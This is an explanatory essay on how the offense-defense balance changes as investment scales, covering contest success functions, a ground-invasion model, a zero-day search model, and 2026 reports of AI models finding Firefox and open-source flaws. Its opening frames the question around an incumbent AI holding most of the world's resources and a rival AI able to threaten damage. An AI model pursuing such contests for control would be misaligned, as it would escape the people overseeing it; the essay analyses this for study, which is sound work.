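# How the Offense-Defense Balance Shifts as Capabilities Scale

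## What the offense-defense balance is and what it means for it to scale

The offense-defense balance is a concept from international security that describes how easy it is to attack relative to defending. Political scientists have used it to explain why wars were frequent in some periods and rare in others. Most of that work compares technologies, such as machine guns, which may have helped defenders, and tanks, which may have helped attackers. Much less of it examines what happens when both sides have more of the same weapons. If two neighboring countries each double their armies, does invasion become easier or harder? If attackers and defenders both double their spending on the search for software flaws, do break-ins become more or less common? Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) expressed this question mathematically in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* By "scaling" they mean how the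 balance changes as investment in a conflict grows.

The answer matters a great deal when the two sides are unequal. Suppose one AI, or one power equipped with AI, came first and now holds most of the world's resources (the incumbent). A second AI (the late rival) then appears with a tiny fraction of those resources and perhaps older technology. The incumbent would presumably win any contest for control, but it might still prefer to leave the rival alone if the rival could hurt it badly enough. The incumbent can protect itself by growing if growth makes defense easier. But if growth makes attack easier, getting richer does not make it safe, and a rival with a thousandth of its resources might be threatening enough to deter it.

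### From Jervis to a cost ratio

Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma (the problem that one state's efforts to protect itself can make its neighbors less safe) is the usual starting point. Jervis described the ease of attack both by how much a given investment in attack achieves against a given investment in defense and by how much a side gains by moving first. Most later writers kept only the first description.

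Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security at Harvard, expressed the first idea as a ratio in 1995. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a defender that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance similarly in 1998, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

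Garfinkel and Dafoe point out a difference between these similar definitions. A balance of 3:1, with nothing further specified, implies that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million and that $3 billion is just enough to beat $1 billion. Nobody argued that the ratio is the same at every level of spending; it follows from the form of the definition. Glaser and Kaufmann tie their ratio to what the defender has deployed, so it can change with the level of spending, though they did not draw attention to this.

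(There is also an old military rule of thumb that attackers need three-to-one odds. That rule concerns the concentration of forces at the point where the attacker tries to break through. It does not fix the ratio of the two armies as a whole, since an attacker can mass its troops in one place.)

Lynn-Jones (2001) later came close to the scaling question in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*. To show that one could measure the balance at all, he imagined an annual exercise at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander gets a fixed budget, and the attacking commander's budget grows until the attackers win at some chosen rate, such as 70 or 90 percent of the time. The budget they needed is the measure for that year. A footnote adds that one might run the exercise with brigades and again with divisions, in case the balance varies with the size of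 the force, and then perhaps average the results. Averaging is reasonable for tracking technology from year to year, but it would hide how the balance varies with size, which is what one wants to know in the case of the incumbent and the late rival.

### Contest success functions

To do without the fixed ratio, one needs a more general object. A contest success function is a formula that takes what the attacker and the defender each invest and returns the success the attacker can expect. With A for the attacker's investment, D for the defender's and S for success, Garfinkel and Dafoe write:

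E[S] = F(A, D)

where E[S] is the expected, or average, value of S.

Success and investment can each be measured in different units. Success could mean the territory captured, the economic value of that territory, or simply whether the attack succeeded. Investment could mean money, military capability, or the sacrifice each side makes. Even the direction of scaling can depend on the unit. If both armies double in size and twice as many attackers get through, the attack is more successful by the number of soldiers who get through, but not by their share of the attacking force.

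Economists have used functions of this kind for decades, on lobbying, lawsuits and sports as well as war. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, survey the main types. In the commonest one, the attacker's probability of winning is

Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Dᵐ)

where m sets how strongly extra effort tells. Multiply both investments by the same number and that number cancels, so the probability stays where it was. Scale has dropped out. One can build in a defender's advantage by counting each unit of defense three times; with m = 1 the formula becomes A / (A + 3D), and the attacker reaches even odds when A is three times D, whether the sums are in thousands or in billions. This is more or less the 3:1 balance again. Jia and colleagues suggest that the form probably owes its popularity to its analytical convenience, which is not much of a reason to believe it about wars.

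The main alternative makes success depend on the difference between the two efforts. In the version that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed, the attacker's probability of winning is

1 / (1 + exp[k(D − A)])

where k sets how much a given difference matters. Take k = 0.04, an attacker with 50 units and a defender with 100. The attacker wins about 12 percent of the time. Double both sides, to 100 and 200, and the figure falls to about 2 percent, although the attacker still has exactly half of what the defender has. Under the ratio formula with m = 1 it would have been one third both times. (Two equal sides stay at even odds under either formula, and under Hirshleifer's a stronger attacker gains from the doubling.)

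Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit battles under idealized conditions, with a uniform battlefield and full information, and the difference form to suit conflicts with hiding places, poor information and exhausted victors. But neither formula distinguishes attack from defense unless someone adds the distinction, and each fixes the effect of scale regardless of the weapons involved. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore leave F unspecified and try to derive it from the details of each form of conflict.

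### Two measures, and what it means for them to scale

Given some F, Garfinkel and Dafoe define two measures of the balance. Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that reaches a set level of success, s:

Rₛ(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = s}

The defender's spending is on top of the fraction so that a higher number means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes one third. A value of 100 would mean the attacker needs to spend only one percent of what the defender spends.

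Success-from-a-ratio turns the question around. Fix the ratio r of the defender's investment to the attacker's, and see how well the attacker does:

Fᵣ(D) = F(D/r, D)

Van Evera had described both ideas less formally in a footnote to *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998). He proposed measuring either the chance that an aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources or the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of conquest.

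Suppose the incumbent invests 1,000 times as much in defense as the late rival invests in attack, and let s be the level of damage the rival must be able to threaten. If investing more in attack never hurts the attacker, the rival can reach s if and only if Rₛ(D) is at least 1,000. If Rₛ(D) is lower, Fᵣ(D) with r = 1,000 gives the damage the rival could expect to do.

Both measures are functions of D, so either can change as D grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the change offensive scaling if the measure rises, meaning attack is getting easier, and defensive scaling if it falls. They expect the two measures to move together in most cases. In OD-scaling, short for offensive-then-defensive, growth helps the attacker while investment is low and the defender once investment is high. All three terms describe the direction of change, not the level, so defending can remain far easier than attacking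 for a long time while the balance undergoes offensive scaling.

Their first illustration is a border wall. A defender with a 100-mile border can afford only 50 miles of wall, so the attacker goes around the end and the wall gives little protection. If both sides' budgets double, the wall covers the whole border, and the attacker, whose army has also doubled, has to break through it. The second 50 miles are worth far more than the first. The ratio-for-success is high while the gap is open, because a modest force can get through, and it drops once the gap closes, because the attacker then needs a much larger force. This is defensive scaling, and it results from larger budgets rather than any new invention.

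Garfinkel and Dafoe's real-world example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications along part of the country's eastern border. France did not extend the line along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany's 1940 plan took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. This is a counterfactual about a single campaign, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it proves that the mechanism decided the outcome. The wall example also leaves out the early stage of OD-scaling, in which growth helps the attacker. Their fuller model of a ground invasion includes that stage.

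### Three ways technology moves the balance

Technology can affect conflict in three ways. First, it can introduce a new form of conflict with its own offense-defense balance, and cyberattacks are the standard example. Second, it can change the success function of an existing form of conflict. Armies of a given size fought differently with early twentieth-century weapons than with mid-nineteenth-century ones, and historians often say that trench warfare in the First World War surprised the European powers because they had not seen how much machine guns and barbed wire helped the defender. Third, it can make both sides richer or their weapons cheaper, so that they invest more in a conflict whose success function stays the same.

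Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that scholars understandably neglected the third pathway because the classic subject was ground war, often with the number of soldiers as the input, and technology does not increase that number very directly. Software is easier to multiply, since an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing. The same may become true of robots. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the military analyst Paul Scharre, who has suggested that falling manufacturing costs could one day allow swarms of billions of drones.

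Whether a change belongs to the second pathway or the third depends on how investment is measured. If both sides adopt a program that finds software flaws ten times faster, the same budget gives a different result, so the success function has changed when investment is measured in dollars. Measured in units of search capability, both sides have multiplied their investment by ten and the function is the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the second description when they treat progress in AI as a kind of scaling. That description is fair as long as the new tools only do more of the same job as the old ones. It would not cover a self-replicating weapon, which belongs to the first pathway, and curves fitted to armies or software flaws cannot be used to predict where the balance for such a weapon would start.

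### Equal growth, a widening gap and the first strike

It is easy to confuse scaling with two other things that also change as capabilities grow.

Suppose the incumbent has 1,000 units of investment and the rival has 1. If both grow tenfold, they have 10,000 and 10, and the ratio between them is still 1,000, so any change in the rival's prospects is due to scale alone. If the incumbent grows tenfold and the rival does not grow at all, the ratio widens to 10,000. This change in relative strength always counts against the rival, but the threshold for success may have moved as well. If ratio-for-success rose from 500 to 20,000 over the same period (invented figures), the rival would have gone from harmless to dangerous while falling ten times further behind. With defensive scaling, a rival could keep pace with the incumbent and still lose its ability to do harm.

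The effect of a shift in relative strength also depends on the force ratio an attacker needs to conquer. Van Evera gives the example of two states whose force ratio flips from 2:1 to 1:2. If an attacker needs 3:1, the flip hardly matters, since neither state could conquer the other before or after. If an attacker needs only 1.5:1, the flip reverses which state can conquer the other.

Van Evera uses that example to explain why states are tempted to strike first when conquest is easy, because a surprise attack can quickly shift the ratio. This first-strike advantage, the benefit of moving first with the forces one already has, is the second half of Jervis's original idea. Glaser and Kaufmann proposed treating it as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe do so. Their general model of conflict has a single round in which both sides commit everything they have, so it can't represent an incumbent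 that destroys a rival's factories before the rival has built a weapon, even if the balance would have favored the rival a year later.

### Conquering and hurting

The earliest writers on the balance were concerned with conquest, meaning the defeat of an army and the capture of its territory. Van Evera still uses "offense" to mean taking and holding territory, and by that definition he can say that conquering is almost never easier than defending. The theory's best-known predictions are also about conquest, including Van Evera's argument that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Others dispute how much harm an offensive advantage does. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states fare worst when the advantage is intermediate, because they must spend heavily on arms to deter attacks and the wars that break out are longer and more destructive.

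A late rival can deter the incumbent without being able to conquer anything, as long as it can do unacceptable damage, meaning harm large enough that the incumbent would rather leave it alone than risk the harm. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. The same two parties, with the same A and D, can therefore have one success function for seizing territory and another for destroying a city, and the two can scale in opposite directions. Even if Van Evera's remark about conquest is entirely right, the incumbent can't infer from it whether its cities are safe.

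The balance depends on the actors as well as the objective. Lynn-Jones describes a version of the theory in which the balance has one value for the whole international system at any given time. This version assumes that new technologies spread quickly and that all states can in principle get them. That assumption fails when an incumbent has a long head start and strong reasons to keep its best technology to itself. A rival may then be attacking the incumbent's newer defenses with much older weapons, so even a correct estimate of how the balance scales between equals could be misleading for these two.

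## Why growth can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion shows both stages of OD-scaling and is simple enough to work through by hand.

### An invasion at ten points

A defender has to hold a front with N points where an attacker might strike. The attacker has a force of size A and the defender a force of size D. Success, S, is the size of the force that gets through the line. The breakthrough ratio, B, is the number of attackers it takes to overcome one defender at a given point. M is the largest force that is useful at one point. Beyond M, soldiers and vehicles get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery.

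The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads out evenly and has D/N at each point. The attacker packs M into one point, then M into another, until it runs out of troops. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own deployment while the other side's stayed the same. At each point under attack, the attackers must wipe out the defenders and lose B of their own for every one. Whoever is left gets through. Adding up the points gives

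E[S] = Σ max{0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N)}

where aᵢ is the attacking force at point i. The "max" makes a failed assault count as zero rather than as a negative number, and the "min" stops the defender from packing more than M into a point.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's charts use ten points, a breakthrough ratio of 2 and a maximum concentration of 1. With equal forces, the results are:

| Size of each force | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Attackers lost at each attacked point | Attackers through at each | Total through |
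| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

At size 1, the attacker throws its whole army at one point and meets a tenth of the defending army. It loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. At size 2 it can attack two points at full strength. The defenders at each point have doubled, so fewer attackers survive each assault, but there are two assaults and the total rises to 1.2. At size 3 the extra assault and the heavier losses cancel out. At size 4 the losses win, and the total drops back to 0.8. (Between whole numbers the curve is bumpy. At 2.5 it dips to 1.0, because the half unit left over after two full assaults is only just enough to overcome the defenders at a third point.)

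At size 5, there is half a unit of defenders at every point. Overcoming them takes a full unit of attackers, which is the most that fits, so no attackers get through at this size or any larger one. The defender is safe once D/N is at least M/B, which here means a force of 5, rather than the 10 needed to fill the line to its maximum density.

Ratio-for-success, the number of defending units per attacking unit needed, also rises and then falls. If the attacker's goal is to get one unit through the line, it needs 1.4 units against one defending unit, a ratio of 0.71. Against two it needs 1.8, and the ratio rises to 1.11. Against three it needs 2.8 (1.07), and against four it needs 5 (0.8). Once the defender has more than 4.5 units, no attacking army can reach the goal, however large, because all ten points together would let through less than one unit.

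The early rise in the table appears only if we count the number of troops who get through. As a share of the attacking army, they fall from 80 percent at size 1 to 60, 40, 20 and then zero, so by that measure growth never helps the attacker. The count is probably the better measure for a late rival that only wants to do damage, because the harm depends on how much gets through and the rival may not care what it lost on the way.

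### Troops and space

Soldiers worried about thinly held fronts long before anyone wrote the formula. *Defense at Low Force Levels* (Biddle, Gray and colleagues, 1991), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, traces the first sustained discussion of the problem to European officers in the decades before the First World War. Writers such as Wilhelm Balck and Jean Colin concluded that a frontal assault on machine guns and rapid-fire artillery could no longer succeed, so an attacker had to find a flank or a gap. This led to elaborate calculations of how many men per meter a defender needed to leave no gaps.

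In the late 1930s, the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that the Polish border had too few troops to be safe from Germany but that the French frontier had enough. His reputation suffered when Germany defeated France in 1940. He returned to the idea in 1960 and called it the ratio of troops to space, which later writers call the force-to-space ratio. He argued that an attacker would need odds of more than three to one if the defender's troops were above some minimum density, but that even a modest attack could succeed if they were below it.

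Cold War planners applied this to NATO. Hoag (1967), in *Increasing Returns in Military Production Functions*, compared the alliance's central front in Europe with the line in South Korea. The European front was about four times as long but had only about 35 percent more ready divisions, so its density was roughly a third of Korea's. Hoag thought the Korean standard was probably excessive for Europe. By the late 1980s, most estimates of the minimum density were around one division for every 25 to 30 kilometers. NATO barely had that many divisions, so the figure became an argument against deep cuts.

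Biddle and colleagues built a much more detailed model to test whether there was a minimum. They treat an invasion as a race in which the attacker concentrates at one place and the defender rushes reserves there after discovering where it is. Terrain limits the size of the first assault wave, however large the army behind it, which is the same idea as M. If both armies shrink, the first wave stays the same size but fewer defenders face it, so the attacker starts the race with a bigger lead.

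The base case has equal armies on an 850-kilometer front. As both armies shrink, the attacker takes gradually more ground, with no density at which the defense suddenly fails. At very low force levels the attacker's gains fall again, reaching zero when there are no armies left. So as armies grow from nothing, the attacker's gains first rise and then fall, which is OD-scaling.

The supposed minimum reappeared when Biddle and colleagues stopped the defender from adapting. They limited the depth of its positions to roughly what suits a force of 45,000 armored vehicles, and the defense collapsed once the force fell below about 40,000. A defender free to adapt did much better at low density by holding deeper positions, keeping more troops in reserve and counterattacking more. The minimum in the older literature may therefore have come from an unstated assumption that armies would keep fighting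 the same way as they shrank. Biddle and colleagues tested their theory against a detailed combat simulation, so their results show how models of war behave and are only indirect evidence about real wars.

The curve has the same shape in both models, but its early part has a different cause in each. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a tiny attacking army achieves little because it has few troops to send through the gaps. In the 1991 model, it achieves little because it can't hold captured ground against counterattacks. Biddle and colleagues explicitly exclude raiders, who avoid the opposing army and attack the economy and political infrastructure behind it. A late rival that raided wouldn't need to hold ground, so this limit on small attackers wouldn't apply to it.

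Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate their version of the model with the Normandy landings of June 1944. A long Allied deception campaign raised N by making many landing sites seem plausible, and the German army spread out among them. Landing from the sea was hard even with far superior numbers at the beaches, and by Garfinkel and Dafoe's account the Allies suffered several times the defenders' casualties, which corresponds to a high B. The Allies also seem to have been close to M, since Sword Beach, one of the five landing beaches, was congested. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany might have held every plausible site comfortably. With much smaller ones, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything on the mainland. Neither claim can be tested, so the example illustrates how to apply the model more than it confirms it.

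### Four conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe then generalize the invasion model. In the general version, an attack surface consists of separate points, and each side's investment gives it some coverage of each point, up to a maximum. A local success function gives the result at each point, and a final step combines these results into overall success. Coverage means troops in the invasion model and having found a particular flaw in their software model.

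Four conditions are together enough to produce OD-scaling:

- Local defense superiority: where the defender covers a point as fully as it can, almost nothing gets through there.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender covers every point that fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker's coverage of at least one point so exceeds the defender's that the attacker is likely to achieve something there.
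- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

Without investment, there is no attack. With some investment, gap exploitation lets the attacker succeed at one or more points, and aggregative success means this raises the attacker's overall success. With enough investment, saturation and local superiority let the defender close every point. The attacker's success therefore starts at zero, rises, and returns to zero. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a conflict that fails one of them might still scale this way. They also don't determine how much investment is enough. Even in a conflict that scales this way, the defender could need to invest a million times more than it can afford to become safe.

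Without local defense superiority, the attacker in the ten-point invasion never loses its gains. If B is 0.5, for example, one attacker can overcome two defenders. With equal forces, the total getting through rises to 5 when each force reaches size 10 and fills all ten points, and it stays there however much more they invest. A common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats many defenses at once, could have a similar effect. If every post relies on the same sensor and the attacker learns to blind it, covering every point gives little protection.

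Gap exploitation fails when the defense has no gaps. If the front is a single mountain pass, an attacker with equal forces always meets the whole defending army, loses, and gains nothing from growth. The same happens on a wide front if the defender has captured the attacker's plans. In this model, an attacker with equal forces can exploit a gap only if the front has more than B points. An attacker with a thousandth of the defender's force would need more than 2,000 points.

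Whether an attacker succeeds in aggregate depends partly on its goal. Suppose it must break through at eight of the ten points at once. With equal forces, it can't attack eight points until size 8, but no attacks get through from size 5 onward, so it never succeeds. If three points are enough, it succeeds at sizes 3 and 4 and fails at larger ones. An attacker that aims to make the defender spend ruinous sums on protection can succeed even if nothing gets through.

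That leaves defensive saturation, which seems to me the most fragile of the four.

Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves doubt that this pattern holds for missile defense, since interceptors packed densely enough to form a wall would get in each other's way. The pattern also depends on the attack surface staying the same size while the defender covers it.

### Attrition, reinforcements and a single round

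For simplicity, the invasion model assumes that losses follow a linear rule, all points are alike, no reinforcements arrive during the battle, and the defender can't anticipate where the attack will come. Garfinkel and Dafoe varied each assumption in a robustness analysis and report that reasonable changes, such as allowing reinforcements or using a more realistic rule for losses, don't change the basic mechanism. They reached the same conclusion for their software model.

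Hoag describes the best-known alternative to the rule for losses used here, Lanchester's square law, under which an advantage in numbers counts for more than in proportion. An army outnumbered two to one loses about twice as many units as its opponent in the first volley, so it is outnumbered by more than two to one in the second, and the gap keeps widening. If the ten-point case uses a square law, with the same deployments and 2:1 break-even ratio, the totals getting through at sizes 1 to 5 become 0.98, 1.83, 2.4, 2.4 and 0. The attacker does better in the middle of the range but still gets nothing through at size 5.

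Time is harder to deal with because the general model has only one round, with no second wave and no defender who learns from the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they say they have not explored this in depth. The 1991 model offers some support, at least for ground war, because it follows the race between the assault and the reserves and still produces OD-scaling.

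The 1991 model is weaker support for this pattern when the attacker wants to do damage. Reserves that arrive a day late can retake a town, but they can't undo its destruction. Much of the defender's protection at low density in the model comes from being able to give ground and win it back, which doesn't help an incumbent whose losses are permanent.

### When the attack surface grows

The safe end of the curve depends on the number of points being fixed, though Garfinkel and Dafoe do not list this among the four assumptions of the invasion model. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies their result to organizations with weak cybersecurity, explicitly states the equivalent condition for software. The number of flaws is finite "for any fixed system", but few systems stay fixed for long.

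With two units on each side and ten points, as before, 1.2 units get through. If the number of points doubles whenever the armies double, there are 20 points at four units each and 40 at eight. The defense stays at 0.2 units per point, and the force getting through grows from 1.2 to 2.4 to 4.8 units. With ten points throughout, it would have fallen from 1.2 to 0.8 to zero. If the number of points grows only with the square root of the armies' size, saturation still occurs, but at 12.5 units per side instead of 5. If the number of points grows faster than the armies, there are fewer defending units per point as the armies grow.

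So the defender needs its coverage to grow faster than the surface. It also needs M not to rise too quickly. If attackers could usefully pack two units into a point, closing the ten-point line would take 10 defending units. Geometry sometimes helps. A country that quadruples in area while keeping its shape has a border only twice as long, so an army that grows with the land can eventually fill the border. But if the defender must guard every city separately, and the number of cities grows with the land, it gets no such advantage. An incumbent that can stop everything at the perimeter is much better placed than one that has to protect each valuable thing inside it.

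Rising capability could also enlarge the attack surface by exposing targets that are safe today only because attacking them isn't worth the trouble. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents make cyberattacks economically viable by running many of them in parallel. If so, defenders must also protect systems that nobody bothered to attack by hand. *Core Collapse*, a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes attackers as choosing the space they search, while defenders must cover the space they inherit.

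Greater capability can also shrink the attack surface. Defenders can block a pass, abandon an exposed outpost or replace a badly written program. The Cloud Security Alliance expects AI to reduce the number of newly introduced software flaws over time, but for now it sees a benefit mainly for defenders who can act on AI's findings and ship fixes. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, and the answer could easily differ between software and physical defense.

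A surface can also be larger than the defender thinks. Biddle and colleagues recall that the French in May 1940 and the Americans in December 1944 both underestimated how well the Ardennes forest suited an offensive, and the German army caught them badly prepared. Suppose the defender in the ten-point case knows of only nine points. An attacker who finds the tenth can send one unit through unopposed, whether the defender has 10 units or 1,000. If the attacker's goal is to get one unit through, ratio-for-success then equals D and rises without limit as the defender grows. The obvious remedy is to hold troops behind the line, provided they can reach the intruder before it does its damage.

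An attacker facing a saturated front has good reason to look for an unguarded route, and new technology may supply one. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) addresses this by limiting OD-scaling to quantitative change, which expands an existing form of force, as distinct from qualitative change, which introduces a new one. The first dreadnought battleships were a qualitative change, and the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was a quantitative one. New forms of force bring new tactics, which both sides work out partly by trial and error. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that the greatest effect of AI might come from a qualitative change that nobody has foreseen.

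This is a fair reply, but it shows only that growth can help the incumbent close the attack routes it knows about if those routes multiply more slowly than its defenses and full coverage works. How often new routes open is an empirical question, and software is one of the few fields where researchers can begin to count them.

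## Finding software flaws: the case where scaling can be observed

A zero-day is a software flaw that its developers and users don't know about, so nobody has repaired it. Governments and criminal groups reportedly stockpile zero-days. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear site, relied on four Windows zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe model the hunt for zero-days in detail, after first modeling ground invasion. For a given system, they treat everyone who wants its zero-days as a single attacker and everyone who wants it repaired as a single defender.

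### Ten flaws and two searchers

Suppose a system contains N flaws. Both sides search for them, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until there are none left. Each side finds a random share, independently of the other, and no new flaws appear during the search. A flaw that the defender also finds is useless to the attacker. The number of usable flaws the attacker can expect is then

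E[S] = min{N, A} × (N − min{N, D}) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the chance that the defender missed any given one. With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Chance the defender missed each | Usable flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
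| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

This is also OD-scaling, and it meets the same four conditions as the invasion model. The attacker does best when the defender has found exactly half the flaws. That remains true if the attacker searches a tenth as hard as the defender, although it then gets only a tenth as many usable flaws. So the effect of further growth on both sides depends on the share of flaws the defender has found. Such growth helps the attacker even when the defender has found 1,000 flaws out of 10,000.

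The ratio of attacker effort to defender effort needed for success follows the same curve. To expect to find one usable flaw out of ten, the attacker needs 2 units of effort if the defender uses 5, and 10 units if the defender uses 9. If the defender uses more than 9, the attacker can't expect to find one, no matter how much it searches.

### Overlap and Rescorla's objection

The defender benefits only from overlap, meaning flaws that both sides find. At effort 5 in the example, the two sides have 2.5 flaws in common on average. The attacker would have no flaws to exploit if both sides used the same tool and it found the same five for each, but would have five if the two sides found entirely different flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools may produce more overlap than people searching in their own ways, and they find in their robustness analysis that this would help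 the defender. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues similarly in its April 2026 post *The zero-days are numbered* that as long as people can find flaws that machines can't, an attacker can spend months of skilled work on a single flaw and be fairly sure that the defender's tools have missed it.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by finding software flaws. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, he reasoned that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw, so fixing it takes almost nothing away from the attacker. If so, scaling up the search on both sides would strongly favor attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered a study by Ablon and Bogart the most sophisticated work available in 2019 on whether different people find the same flaws. The study supported Rescorla's premise but did not settle the matter.

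The zero-day model leads to the same conclusion as Rescorla at low levels of effort. If there are 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the defender's work removes, on average, only one of the attacker's flaws. The disagreement is about whether defenders can ever find a large enough share of the flaws that the two sides often find the same ones. Until recently, that looked unrealistic for any large program.

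### Firefox in 2026

Firefox is probably the best-documented test. In 2025 its developers fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes early in 2026. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single release in April, 180 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives a total of 423 security fixes for April, only 41 of them for flaws that outsiders had reported. At least two of the flaws Mozilla has described were 15 or more years old, so years of human and automated searching had missed them.

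Mozilla and Anthropic both think the search for flaws has an end. "The defects are finite," Mozilla wrote in April. *How Anthropic's Mythos has rewritten Firefox's approach to cybersecurity* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an event, "There are only so many bugs to find." Both statements describe the zero-day model with a fixed N.

If Firefox were running out of flaws, stronger tools should eventually find fewer serious ones. So far that hasn't clearly happened. Mythos found about twelve times as many as its predecessor, and Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not yet found them all. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that a rival company's model had found 81 more. Some of these may be in code written since the spring, but probably not all of them are.

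Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, reported 76 flaws in Firefox at the end of September. A month later Firefox 159 fixed 167, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). These totals are well below April's and well above those of 2025, but they may not be comparable with either, because Mozilla now releases new versions more often and has changed how it lists flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that counts of published flaws are not a reliable measure of security on their own. Google fixed a record 429 flaws in its Chrome browser in June, so there was no sign by then that flaws in Chrome were running out either.

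In principle, we could estimate what share of all flaws a search has found by comparing it with a second, independent search. If the first search also found a fifth of the flaws that the second one did, then the first has found about a fifth of all the flaws. The 81 new Firefox flaws can't be used this way because the count excludes any that Mozilla already knew about.

Counting flaws also overstates the danger in one respect. Firefox has several layers of protection, and an attacker usually has to combine flaws in different layers to take control of a computer, so an attacker left with one usable flaw may not be able to do much with it.

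### Finding is faster than fixing

Mozilla could fix so many flaws because it assigned many people to the work, but many projects have nobody to spare. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's spring effort. 何 (2026) reported in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that by November the Firefox team was spending 27 percent of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10 percent a year earlier.

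The clearest evidence of this comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give makers of important software access to Mythos. By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. By May 22, it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, or 6 percent, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By the end of November, the count was 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, with 629 confirmed repairs, or 12 percent, according to *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026). The share repaired may have doubled, if the two counts are of the same kind.

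*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much bleaker. It counted 217 repairs out of 37,966 findings in early November, or 0.6 percent. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 repairs. But only 7,349 of the findings were public, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Outsiders also can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's own and accepted only part of the criticism. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier had already found the low number of repairs odd and considered Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

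VulnCheck's figures also give a rough idea of how often rivals find the same flaws. Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates, which is 4 percent of all findings, or 23 percent of the public ones if all the duplicates are public. Only the lower figure would support Rescorla's argument. Some duplicates may match Anthropic's own earlier reports, and those would not be evidence of overlap between rivals.

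Part of the delay is deliberate. Anthropic's *glasswing initial update* describes the industry convention of keeping a flaw secret for 90 days after its discovery, or for about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic plans a 30-day period for the more serious flaws from January 2027. But the main bottleneck is the human capacity to check, report and repair flaws, according to Anthropic's May report, excerpted in skybrian's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to a passage quoted on longform.social.

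In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) expects some of this gap to persist even if defenders use AI to attack their own systems, because an attacker only has to get in, while a defender must turn each discovery into a change that doesn't break anything, across many systems at once. This argument is plausible, but it isn't derived from the paper's formal model, which doesn't treat discovery and repair separately.

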